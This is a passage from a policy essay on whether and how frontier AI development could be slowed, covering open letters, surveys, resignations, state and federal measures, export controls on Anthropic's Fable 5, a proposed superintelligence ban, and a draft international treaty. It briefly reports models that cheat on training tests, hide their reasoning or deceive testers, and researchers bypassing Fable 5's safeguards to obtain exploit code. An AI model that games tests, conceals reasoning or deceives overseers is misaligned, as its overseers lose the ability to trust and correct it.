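AI researchers would also find it harder to list forbidden experiments, because developers often cannot predict what a larger model will be able to do. According to Zvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI has suggested tracking progress by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but nobody knows which value would mark a dangerous model. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), OpenAI's founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman also proposed, in a 30 November memo, shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Laboratories would have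 to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. This resembles Asilomar's rising levels of precaution, but biologists already had sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria to use at each level, whereas nobody yet has an equivalent for superintelligence.

### What the open letters asked for

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It attracted more than 30,000 signatures, according to *Pause Advocacy*, but no major developer paused. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company that July.

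Developers were training the models that would overtake GPT-4, but no rival did so on Epoch's index until February 2024. Anyone who looked only at released models might therefore have thought that the developers had paused. Without some way to see inside laboratories, a voluntary pause will be hard to tell from an ordinary gap between releases.

Two months after the pause letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, but it did not commit them to anything. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went much further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supported the project. The 2015 summit on genome editing had set nearly the same two conditions.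 According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, more than 50,000 people signed the call for a ban, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time. But most of them did not work for frontier developers, so they had no frontier AI work of their own to stop.

Employees of frontier AI companies signed the next major letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July. They warned that automating AI research might make capabilities grow faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked only that the US government support international work on technical and governance tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

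On the first day there were 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*. The total later passed 1,300. The leading names included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Thinking Machines. None of the leading signatories worked for a Chinese developer. Zvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noticed that SpaceX's AI business was also missing, and quoted a count of the signatories at three companies:

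| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,567 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,473 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,219 |

The employee totals presumably include sales, legal and office staff, so the share among researchers is probably higher.

The letter was easy to sign because it did not ask anyone to slow down yet and avoided the word "pause". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories disagree about what should come next. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon need an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who signed as viemccoy promised to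 fight any permanent pause. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted laboratories to start designing the tools without waiting for the government.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter played down the danger. He argued that the authorities would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed over whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. Zvi shares much of his alarm but thinks, probably rightly, that a blunter letter would have lost too many signatures. The letter's broad support is useful evidence of what people inside the companies fear, but weak evidence of what they would give up. Berg and his colleagues stopped some of their own experiments when they published their letter, while the AI employees kept working and asked a government to prepare for a possible slowdown.

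### What surveys of researchers show

The wider field is more divided than the letters suggest. The 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers included a question about what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. In a survey of 475 people for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, about 70% opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to control AGI fully.

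These researchers acknowledged the danger. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question specified a loss of control. Nolan (2026) compares these figures with estimates from researchers at the frontier in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Many people who accept a risk of that size evidently still don't want a general slowdown.

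A conditional pause is more popular. *Coordinated Pausing*, which sets out Alaga and Schuett's scheme for automatic pauses, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that AGI laboratories should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The sample was small, and it is easier to agree on a pause before anyone has to decide what counts as "sufficiently dangerous".

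All these surveys predate the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. More recent evidence comes from inside Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who saw AI's power dangerously outpacing human control. Some insiders wanted their companies to stop training new models, while others believed they could fix the problem, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. They worried mainly about models that learn to cheat on the tests used in training and models that conceal their reasoning. But people who talk to a reporter are not a random sample, so we can't tell from these accounts how many of their colleagues agree.

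### Can staff use their bargaining power?

Several researchers have resigned in protest. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, left in February 2026, warning that the "world is in peril". Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June, after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon, according to NDTV's *AI Could Kill All Humans*. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and he left two months before his shares were due to vest, according to NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*.

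Coxon's departure got more attention than most because people still at Anthropic supported him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, estimated a more than 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, said that more senior employees were more concerned, but that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors kept the companies building AI.

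Resignations are a form of attrition, and they remove very few people. If all 1,095 signatories at the three companies in the table above had quit and the companies could not replace them, their combined staff would have shrunk by about 4%. If progress had slowed in proportion, a year's worth would have taken about 16 days longer. The slowdown might have been larger because the signatories included chief scientists, but rivals would have hired many of those who quit. Researchers slow the field more by leaving it than by changing employers. But when people leave because they care about safety, the remaining staff may be less inclined to object to the next dangerous step.

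Collective threats are more powerful than individual ones. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless he returned. He was back within five days. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs. The employees also had a financial reason to keep the company intact, since they would soon be able to sell shares at a high price. A strike for slower progress would put their own wealth at risk, and they might not have another employer ready to hire them.

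The money involved has grown since then. Anthropic went public in November 2026, after reports that it might be worth nearly $2 trillion, and many of its employees own shares. OpenAI needs investors to pay for its computing power, and new capabilities help attract them. Some employees at both companies want their leaders to agree on when and how to slow down, but Parekh reports deep distrust between Altman and Amodei.

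The labour market still favours AI specialists. In the San Francisco Bay Area, demand for software engineers has fallen by 42% since 2022 while AI-related jobs have risen by 37%, according to CNews' *Нейросети побеждают программистов* (2026). A company that lost its best training researchers would have trouble replacing them quickly. This advantage may not last, however, because Anthropic's models already write most of the code that the company adds to its own systems. As AI becomes able to do more of the research, a strike by human researchers would disrupt their employer less.

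Employees also have to be able to voice concerns. In 2024 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter asking for protection from retaliation, because broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. Several of the foreign scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans kept quiet, and frontier AI laboratories are far more secretive than universities.

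Employers can more easily ignore a letter that contains no threat. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly 1,000 employees of the two companies urged them early in 2026 to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Google signed its Pentagon deal anyway. Its employees had more success in 2018 over Project Maven, when some resigned, but other contractors took over the work. Other companies could likewise take over work that staff at one AI company refused to do. A joint refusal by staff at all eight leading developers would work like a common rule, but Chinese and American researchers would have to trust one another to keep refusing.

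### Would pressure turn researchers against safety?

Some people who fear AI have opposed campaigns for restraint because the campaigns might turn researchers against safety advocates. In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander pointed out that people working on AI safety and people building more capable AI were often friends. Public criticism might destroy those friendships, which had helped get safety taken seriously inside the laboratories. It might also mostly discourage the companies that cared enough to listen, leaving reckless ones in the lead. Steven Byrnes expected a campaign for regulation to fail because voters, politicians and businesses like research, jobs and cures for diseases. Meanwhile, AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites", so the campaign would lose potential allies without slowing AI development.

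Grace replies that asking for caution is cooperating with researchers, since most of them don't want to destroy the world and many already think AI might do so. She also denies that researchers have any right to endanger everyone else, so objecting doesn't betray them. Researchers might still respond badly, but she thinks safety advocates should describe this as a risk of punishment rather than describe their own objections as wrong. Talk of betrayal could itself make researchers feel attacked. Even if safety advocates have friendships to protect, plenty of other people could campaign instead.

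Even if Grace's moral argument is right, the practical worry remains, because people can resent a justified demand. But events since 2022 suggest that Alexander and Byrnes overestimated the resentment. Two months after the 2023 pause letter, the heads of three leading laboratories signed a warning about extinction. In 2026 more than 1,300 employees asked for the means to slow their own field, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. When Coxon accused his employer of gambling with people's lives, two of its team leaders publicly agreed with parts of his warning.

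Alexander could fairly answer that years of friendly contact made this possible. Almost half of the July signatures came from Anthropic, where safety advocates have the closest ties. The letter was also polite and asked for nothing that would cost its signatories money. A demand that they stop training the next model would test the relationship much more, and the surveys suggest that many researchers outside these companies would reject such a demand.

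## How far can one government slow AI on its own?

The employees who signed the July 2026 letter appealed to the US government because it can restrict every developer in the country, including those who see no danger. Developers abroad would still be free to continue, so a national law's effect on the whole field depends on how far behind they are and how much they rely on the country that passes it.

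### Technologies that nobody finished

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 possible cases in which states or companies delayed a technology, gave it up or never built it, though he thinks many need further study. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) argues that this history should make people somewhat less pessimistic about restraining AI. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped radiological weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. American planners abandoned nuclear-powered aircraft and cruise missiles. Soviet officials stopped a national computer network that might have become an early internet. In the early 1990s the American defence research agency DARPA ended a ten-year programme to build "machines that think" and spent the money on more practical computing.

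Few of these decisions were purely about danger. High costs, rivalry between ministries and doubts that the technology would work also played a part. Some of the explanations are disputable. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the more masculine image of petrol cars, but until recently batteries could not match a petrol engine.

The list also leaves out the technologies that people tried to stop and couldn't, so we can't use it to estimate how often restraint succeeds. Maas points to a bias in the other direction, which is that people remember the weapons arms control failed to prevent better than the ones nobody built. Nobody knows which bias is larger.

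Nuclear weapons allow a better estimate, because historians have counted the attempts as well as the successes. States undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and about ten produced a bomb, so roughly 70% did not. But the countries that stopped were behind the leaders, the United States and the Soviet Union, which kept building weapons. Several of the countries that stopped also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them.

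Countries have found it easiest to hold back alone when a technology needed long and uncertain work with nothing to sell along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas judged in 2022 that these conditions were weak or absent for AI. The first two still are, since several companies earn billions from each generation of models, but public dislike has grown a great deal.

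### Nuclear power and modified crops

In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission expected nuclear power to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which began work in 1975, kept adding requirements that made reactors slower and more expensive to build. Between 1978 and 2013, nobody in the United States started building a reactor that went on to produce power.

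Regulation was only part of the cause. Utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, including some ordered before the commission existed and well before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than they had expected, and high interest rates made large projects expensive.

Other countries kept building reactors without the Americans. France built more than 50, at first under an American licence, and China and South Korea are still building. For new designs, however, China has drawn on old foreign research. Its experimental molten-salt reactor follows one that an American laboratory ran from 1965 to 1969, and its pebble-bed plant follows a German reactor that started up in 1967. Other countries readily copied what the leader had developed but did much less to replace the research it stopped doing. If AI followed the same pattern,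 an American halt would delay new methods more than the spread of existing ones. The parallel is imperfect, because ordinary reactors worked well enough that few customers wanted new designs, whereas customers for AI pay for every improvement.

Genetically modified crops show how one market's rules can affect producers elsewhere. The European Union approved no new modified crop from late 1998 until May 2004. Farmers elsewhere planted modified crops anyway, and the worldwide area grew from under 2 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million in 2019. Most of that land was planted with soya, maize and cotton, which Europe largely bought as animal feed or didn't need to label.

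Wheat was different because people eat it directly and North American farmers export much of their crop. Monsanto had developed a herbicide-tolerant wheat, but buyers in Europe and Japan didn't want it, and farmers feared that traces of it would drive those customers away. Monsanto shelved it in May 2004. European attitudes also had effects that few Europeans intended. Zambia refused American maize as aid in 2002, while millions of its people were short of food, partly because it feared for its future exports to Europe.

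Europe is a large market for AI too, but an AI company can easily keep a product out of one region. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU a model that could process images, citing unpredictable regulation, and kept developing its models in America. A rule on sales therefore slows developers only if they need the regulated customers badly enough to change how they build models for everyone.

### What governments have required so far

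By December 2026, no government had set a general limit on the pace of frontier AI development. Most existing rules require developers to test their models, publish plans or report accidents.

| Measure | Main requirement | Does it limit the pace? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | Not routinely, but the Commission can take a model off the European market |
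| California's frontier law | Publish a safety plan, report incidents | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar, with faster reporting | No |
| Illinois's frontier law | Safety duties for frontier developers | No |
| White House accord | Internal controls and outside audits, voluntarily | No |
| Export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Deny access to foreign nationals | It stopped sales of two models for 18 days |
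| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Disclose risks, hire auditors, report incidents | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, also a bill | Stop training above 10²⁵ FLOP until rules exist | Yes |

The EU has the strongest standing powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe. The Commission has no power over a training run in California, but a company that expects a recall has a reason to deal with a model's dangers earlier.

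Since January 2026, California's law has required large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. New York will give them 72 hours to report incidents. The New York legislature voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and the bill's sponsors dropped that ban from the final law.

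The Trump administration has mostly tried to weaken state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on these laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). That December an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. Colorado replaced its AI law in May 2026 while facing suits from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC complained that the new version removed many safety and testing requirements.

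Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The Associated Press called it an agreement to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. The accord and the incident reports under state laws may be most useful for slowing AI later, because officials cannot sensibly limit a capability until somebody has measured it.

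### Eighteen days without Fable 5

A government can act much faster against one company than a legislature can against an industry. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later, the US government ordered it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone.

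The government needed no new law because it used export controls, which treat giving a foreigner access to a technology as a kind of export. It issued the order after Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the danger was small because all eight other models the company tested, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, but the government has not published evidence against it. The company also warned that applying the same standard across the industry would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can make its safeguards perfect.

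Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster reports of misuse and computing power for joint research. On 26 June officials let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. They lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that no outsider knew which of the changes had satisfied the Commerce Department.

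The episode is better evidence that a government can act quickly than that it can delay AI development. The order interrupted sales but not the training of later models, though it may have slowed research a little because Anthropic's foreign staff could not use the company's best model. Gold (2026) reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that when the White House then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved customers, OpenAI agreed but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

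An administration that opposes licensing had thus come close to running a licensing system, with no published criteria or appeals process. The same speed would be useful in a real emergency, but officials who can act within hours on a report that the company disputes can also stop the wrong model or favour a company they like.

### A bill to stop the field at home

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would impose a much broader halt. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause all advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had issued safety rules.

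According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the pause in the House version would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP, a threshold that the department could adjust each year. Ten thousand H100 chips can do that much training in about a month, so the pause would affect every leading developer. Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already in use. People who recklessly broke some of the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could lose the right to work in AI for ten years.

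Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* may cover more than superintelligence. It includes any system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Most researchers would call that AGI, and some think it already exists. The bill also covers warning signs such as an ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Developers have already observed deception in tests of current models. A court might therefore have to decide whether products that people use every day are illegal, though Casar says he does not want to pause all AI.

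Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current course. The Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but did not endorse a ban.

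The bill is still in committee and will expire with the old Congress in January, when its sponsors can reintroduce it. Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so even if every Democrat supported the ban, an override would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

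Such a majority is hard to imagine for a complete pause, so the new Congress will probably start with something smaller. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes the threat of a veto will produce light regulation (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). The FRONTIER Act has a sponsor from each party and covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In November its Democratic sponsor proposed changes that would leave stricter state laws in force.

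Sanders has also tried to restrict the supply of computing power. In March he drafted a moratorium on new data centres, to last until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI (Sanders (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*). Existing centres would keep running, so it would have little effect on the next year's models. Over several years it could have a large effect, unless developers built the centres abroad instead.

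### What moves governments

American policy in 2026 changed mostly after alarming events. In April Anthropic withheld its first Mythos model from general release because the model could attack computer systems. Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, wrote in Persuasion that this led the administration to set up voluntary reviews of new models. The administration used export controls against Fable 5 ten days after the order that created the reviews. The Hugging Face attack came in July, and by the end of September the superintelligence bill was before Congress and six companies had signed the White House accord.

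Events like these prompt governments to act quickly, but with the tools they already have. The responses that took effect were voluntary or applied to a single company. A binding law takes longer, and the public may have lost interest before a legislature votes.

Public support for slowing AI was already broad before these incidents. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. A poll for the Future of Life Institute that October found that 64% thought nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever, while 5% wanted fast development with little regulation. The institute campaigns for a ban, so its choice of questions calls for some caution, but the Gallup survey also found that most people favored safety rules over speed.

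People can agree with a pollster without changing their vote, however, and politicians care more about what changes votes. The November elections offered new evidence on whether AI does. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). But the question combined two subjects, so a voter angry about an electricity bill would have given the same answer as one who feared extinction.

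Local votes suggest that electricity bills mattered more. The law firm counts over 40 successful ballot measures to restrict data centres, but Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports about 33 successes out of roughly 45. Landes says the main concerns were utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. Congress seems to have read the result similarly. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permits and protect households from the electricity costs of data centres.

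Slowing AI has wide support, and AI has become a political priority, but slowing it has not yet become one. That may be changing. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants a pause and a ban at the top of the Democrats' agenda on the first day of the new Congress. William Lawrence, a newly elected Democrat from Michigan, campaigned against local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development. Phillips (2026) reported in *Call Me A Radical* that Sanders declared AI a "national emergency" in the Senate on 2 December.

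The industry has spent heavily to keep these demands out of law. Leading the Future, a political fund whose early backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more regulation. Brockman has since joined Altman in proposing limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people, so a company's donations and its public statements can conflict.

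Industry money has achieved less than its donors might have hoped. The trade group CCIA claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, an estimate that depends on its assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI. But it lost the Senate vote 99 to 1, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in May after CCIA asked him to veto it. Industry pressure seems to affect the details of a law more than whether it passes, as New York's decision to drop its rule on dangerous releases suggests.

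Campaigners with less money have tried talking to legislators directly. ControlAI has briefed members of parliament and their staff in Britain, many of whom had never had a meeting on the subject. Miotti reports that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada, about 8% of the roughly 1,900 members of the two parliaments, now warn of extinction from superintelligence and support binding limits, up to a ban. Neither country has limited frontier development, and legislators who sign a statement have not yet had to vote against jobs or investment. Briefings may still matter if an accident occurs, because legislators who already understand the problem can propose a law while the public is paying attention.

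Committee politics can also delay a popular law. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special committee on AI. But some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own authority, according to Lau and colleagues.

### Would a pause at home hand China the lead?

The main objection to all these laws is that foreign developers would continue. Casar acknowledges that people inside and outside the industry oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Trump told the United Nations in September that the United States was leading China "by a lot".

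American developers' released models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones on average. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a law that made every American developer pause would delay the frontier by no more than those seven months, however long the law stayed in force.

But Chinese developers might not keep their pace. The formula for stopping a single developer also works for a country. The next table covers a case in which American developers are one year away from a dangerous capability, China is seven months behind, and the American pause outlasts the delay.

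| Pace of Chinese developers during the pause | Delay to the dangerous capability |
|---|---|
| 10% faster than now | 5 months |
| Unchanged | 7 months |
| 25% slower | 13 months |
| Half as fast | 26 months |

There are good reasons to expect the lower rows. Chinese developers have kept up despite having about a seventh of America's AI compute, partly because they can see what works elsewhere. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on them. If the accusation is accurate, these developers depend on a steady supply of better American models. Once they caught up, they would have to find the next methods themselves, still with far less computing power.

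A badly designed pause would lose some of this advantage. American developers that could not train new models would buy fewer chips, and chipmakers would look for other customers, so a pause would need to keep chip exports to China restricted. Researchers could also move abroad and take their knowledge with them. American rules can sometimes apply to citizens overseas, but many of the industry's researchers are not American.

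The objection also assumes that China wants to race. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet appear bent on reaching superintelligence first, and warn that an American race could provoke China into racing too. China's main AI plan of August 2025 partly supports them, because it sets targets for how widely industry and the public should use AI but none for superintelligence. But a month later, the head of Alibaba named superintelligence as his company's ultimate goal. A government that is content to follow might also change its mind if it saw a chance to lead.

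Another version of the objection is that a pause at home might put less careful developers in the lead. The Future of Life Institute's December 2025 safety index gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+. The three Chinese developers it graded received a D or slightly lower, as did xAI and Meta. By this measure, the United States and China both have less careful developers, and an American law would restrain xAI and Meta along with the most careful developers.

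### When is it worth giving up part of a lead?

People who accept that a pause would cost the United States some of its lead can still disagree about whether to have one. The choice depends on how much safer slower development would be and how much worse it would be if China got there first. Let p be the chance that China arrives first if America races, and let Δ be the amount by which slowing down raises that chance. Let a be the risk of catastrophe if America arrives first after racing, b the risk if it arrives first after slowing down, and c the risk if China arrives first. Slowing down lowers the total risk if

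(1 − p − Δ)(a − b) > Δ(c − a)

Suppose an American slowdown raises China's chance of winning the AI race from 10% to 30%. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 30% if America wins by racing, 20% if it wins after slowing down, and 40% if China wins. The total risk is then 31% with racing and 26% with the slowdown. But if the extra time only reduced the risk from an American win to 28%, the total with the slowdown would be almost 32%, and racing would be slightly safer.

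The numbers are invented, but they separate two disagreements. Some people doubt that more time would make AI much safer. Others think a world dominated by China would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, which in effect sets c close to 100%. In the first example, racing is the better choice when c is above 65%.

Grace disputes the comparison of AI development to an arms race. In a 2023 article for *Time* she compared it instead to a crowd on thin ice with treasure on the far bank. Everyone could reach the treasure by walking carefully, but one person starts to run because a neighbour might run first and would be clumsier. If the ice breaks, everyone drowns, including the person in front, whereas the winner of an ordinary arms race at least gets something. On the ice, each person may do best to walk slowly even if others run, depending on how much one more runner adds to the danger.

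*The Manhattan Trap* (Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing undermines itself. People who want the United States to race typically believe that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals who understand this would see an American project as a threat to their survival and might attack before it finished. Losing control of such a powerful technology could also be disastrous, and a race leaves less time to prevent that. Even if America won and kept control, whoever ran the project might have enough power to ignore courts, elections and Congress.

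Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments should prefer mutual restraint to a race, even one they might win. Each would race mainly because it feared that the other was doing so. They call this a trust dilemma, in which assuring each side that the other will hold back can change what both do. Their argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to be decisive. It is weaker against people who expect advanced AI to bring a large but ordinary advantage, since rivals would then have less reason to attack and the winner would have less power to abuse. But those people also have less reason to treat second place as a disaster.

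In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a serious case for racing. He argues that a large lead gives a country time to be cautious. A country two years ahead could spend six months on safety at the critical moment and still finish first, but a country two months ahead could not. On this view, the United States should build up its lead now and use it later, when the systems are close to dangerous and researchers can learn the most from studying them. An early pause would use up the lead on models that pose less of a threat.

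The timing argument is reasonable, and it doesn't favour unlimited racing. It requires someone to recognise the critical moment and have the authority to stop every American developer then. The companies cannot stop one another, and the voluntary accord does not oblige them to. The American lead might also be gone by then, since China has already reduced it to months and could narrow it further by stealing or copying more. A law could set the conditions for a pause in advance, such as a model that can do most of the work of building its successor, and give an agency the power to verify whether they have been met. The Fable 5 order showed that Washington can enforce a restriction within hours, but its officials had no agreed test for when one was necessary.

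## What would an international halt need to hold?

A law that stopped every American developer would delay the frontier only until Chinese developers caught up. If China stopped too, the delay would last until developers in a third country caught up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think an American pause might gain about six months and a joint pause with China perhaps a couple of years. They want a halt that reaches every country and could last for decades. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a draft treaty.

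### What the draft treaty would forbid

The treaty would ban superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody knows which step would produce such a system, so members would also have to prevent work that materially advances towards one.

The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an executive council that decides by consensus, and each could veto the rulings of a technical body. The head of that body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, and China claims the island. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan accept inspections without signing the agreement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

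The main limits are on the compute used in training. The times in the table assume 10,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their top speed.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to 42 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it | Up to 3 days |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden | Over 3 days |
| Over 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Forbidden | Over 7 hours |

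The upper limit on training compute is a tenth of the threshold at which European law imposes extra safety duties. Between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models, but nobody could improve them much. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than its training compute, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. The technical body could approve larger runs for uses it considered safe, such as medicine or self-driving cars.

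A cap on compute would not stay effective for decades on its own, because algorithms keep improving. Even at the slowest estimated rate, threefold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The draft treaty would therefore ban research that makes general AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to check. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but expect that without a ban, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous.

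Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations, so they would take about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴. Countries would update a register of their chips every 90 days and announce transfers two weeks ahead.

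Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips or chipmaking equipment. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would apply diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then disrupt the project by whatever other means they chose. This last resort is close to the sabotage that MAIM threatens, although members would first have to go through a process for settling disputes.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the plan's weaknesses. They say the political will for it doesn't exist, so they suggest that governments start by exchanging information and add restrictions as they become more worried. The treaty would leave the chips intact, so a country that broke it could start training quickly. If members destroyed the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, but everyone would lose the AI they use now. The limits would work less well if AI came to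 depend less on large training runs. A government might eventually fear a rival's secret project so much that it left the treaty to build superintelligence itself.

### Checking that nobody cheats

Because the two governments don't trust each other, much of the draft deals with verification, which is how each party checks that the others comply. The draft combines five layers of verification because each can miss violations that another might find.

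| Layer | What it could reveal | What existed in December 2026 |
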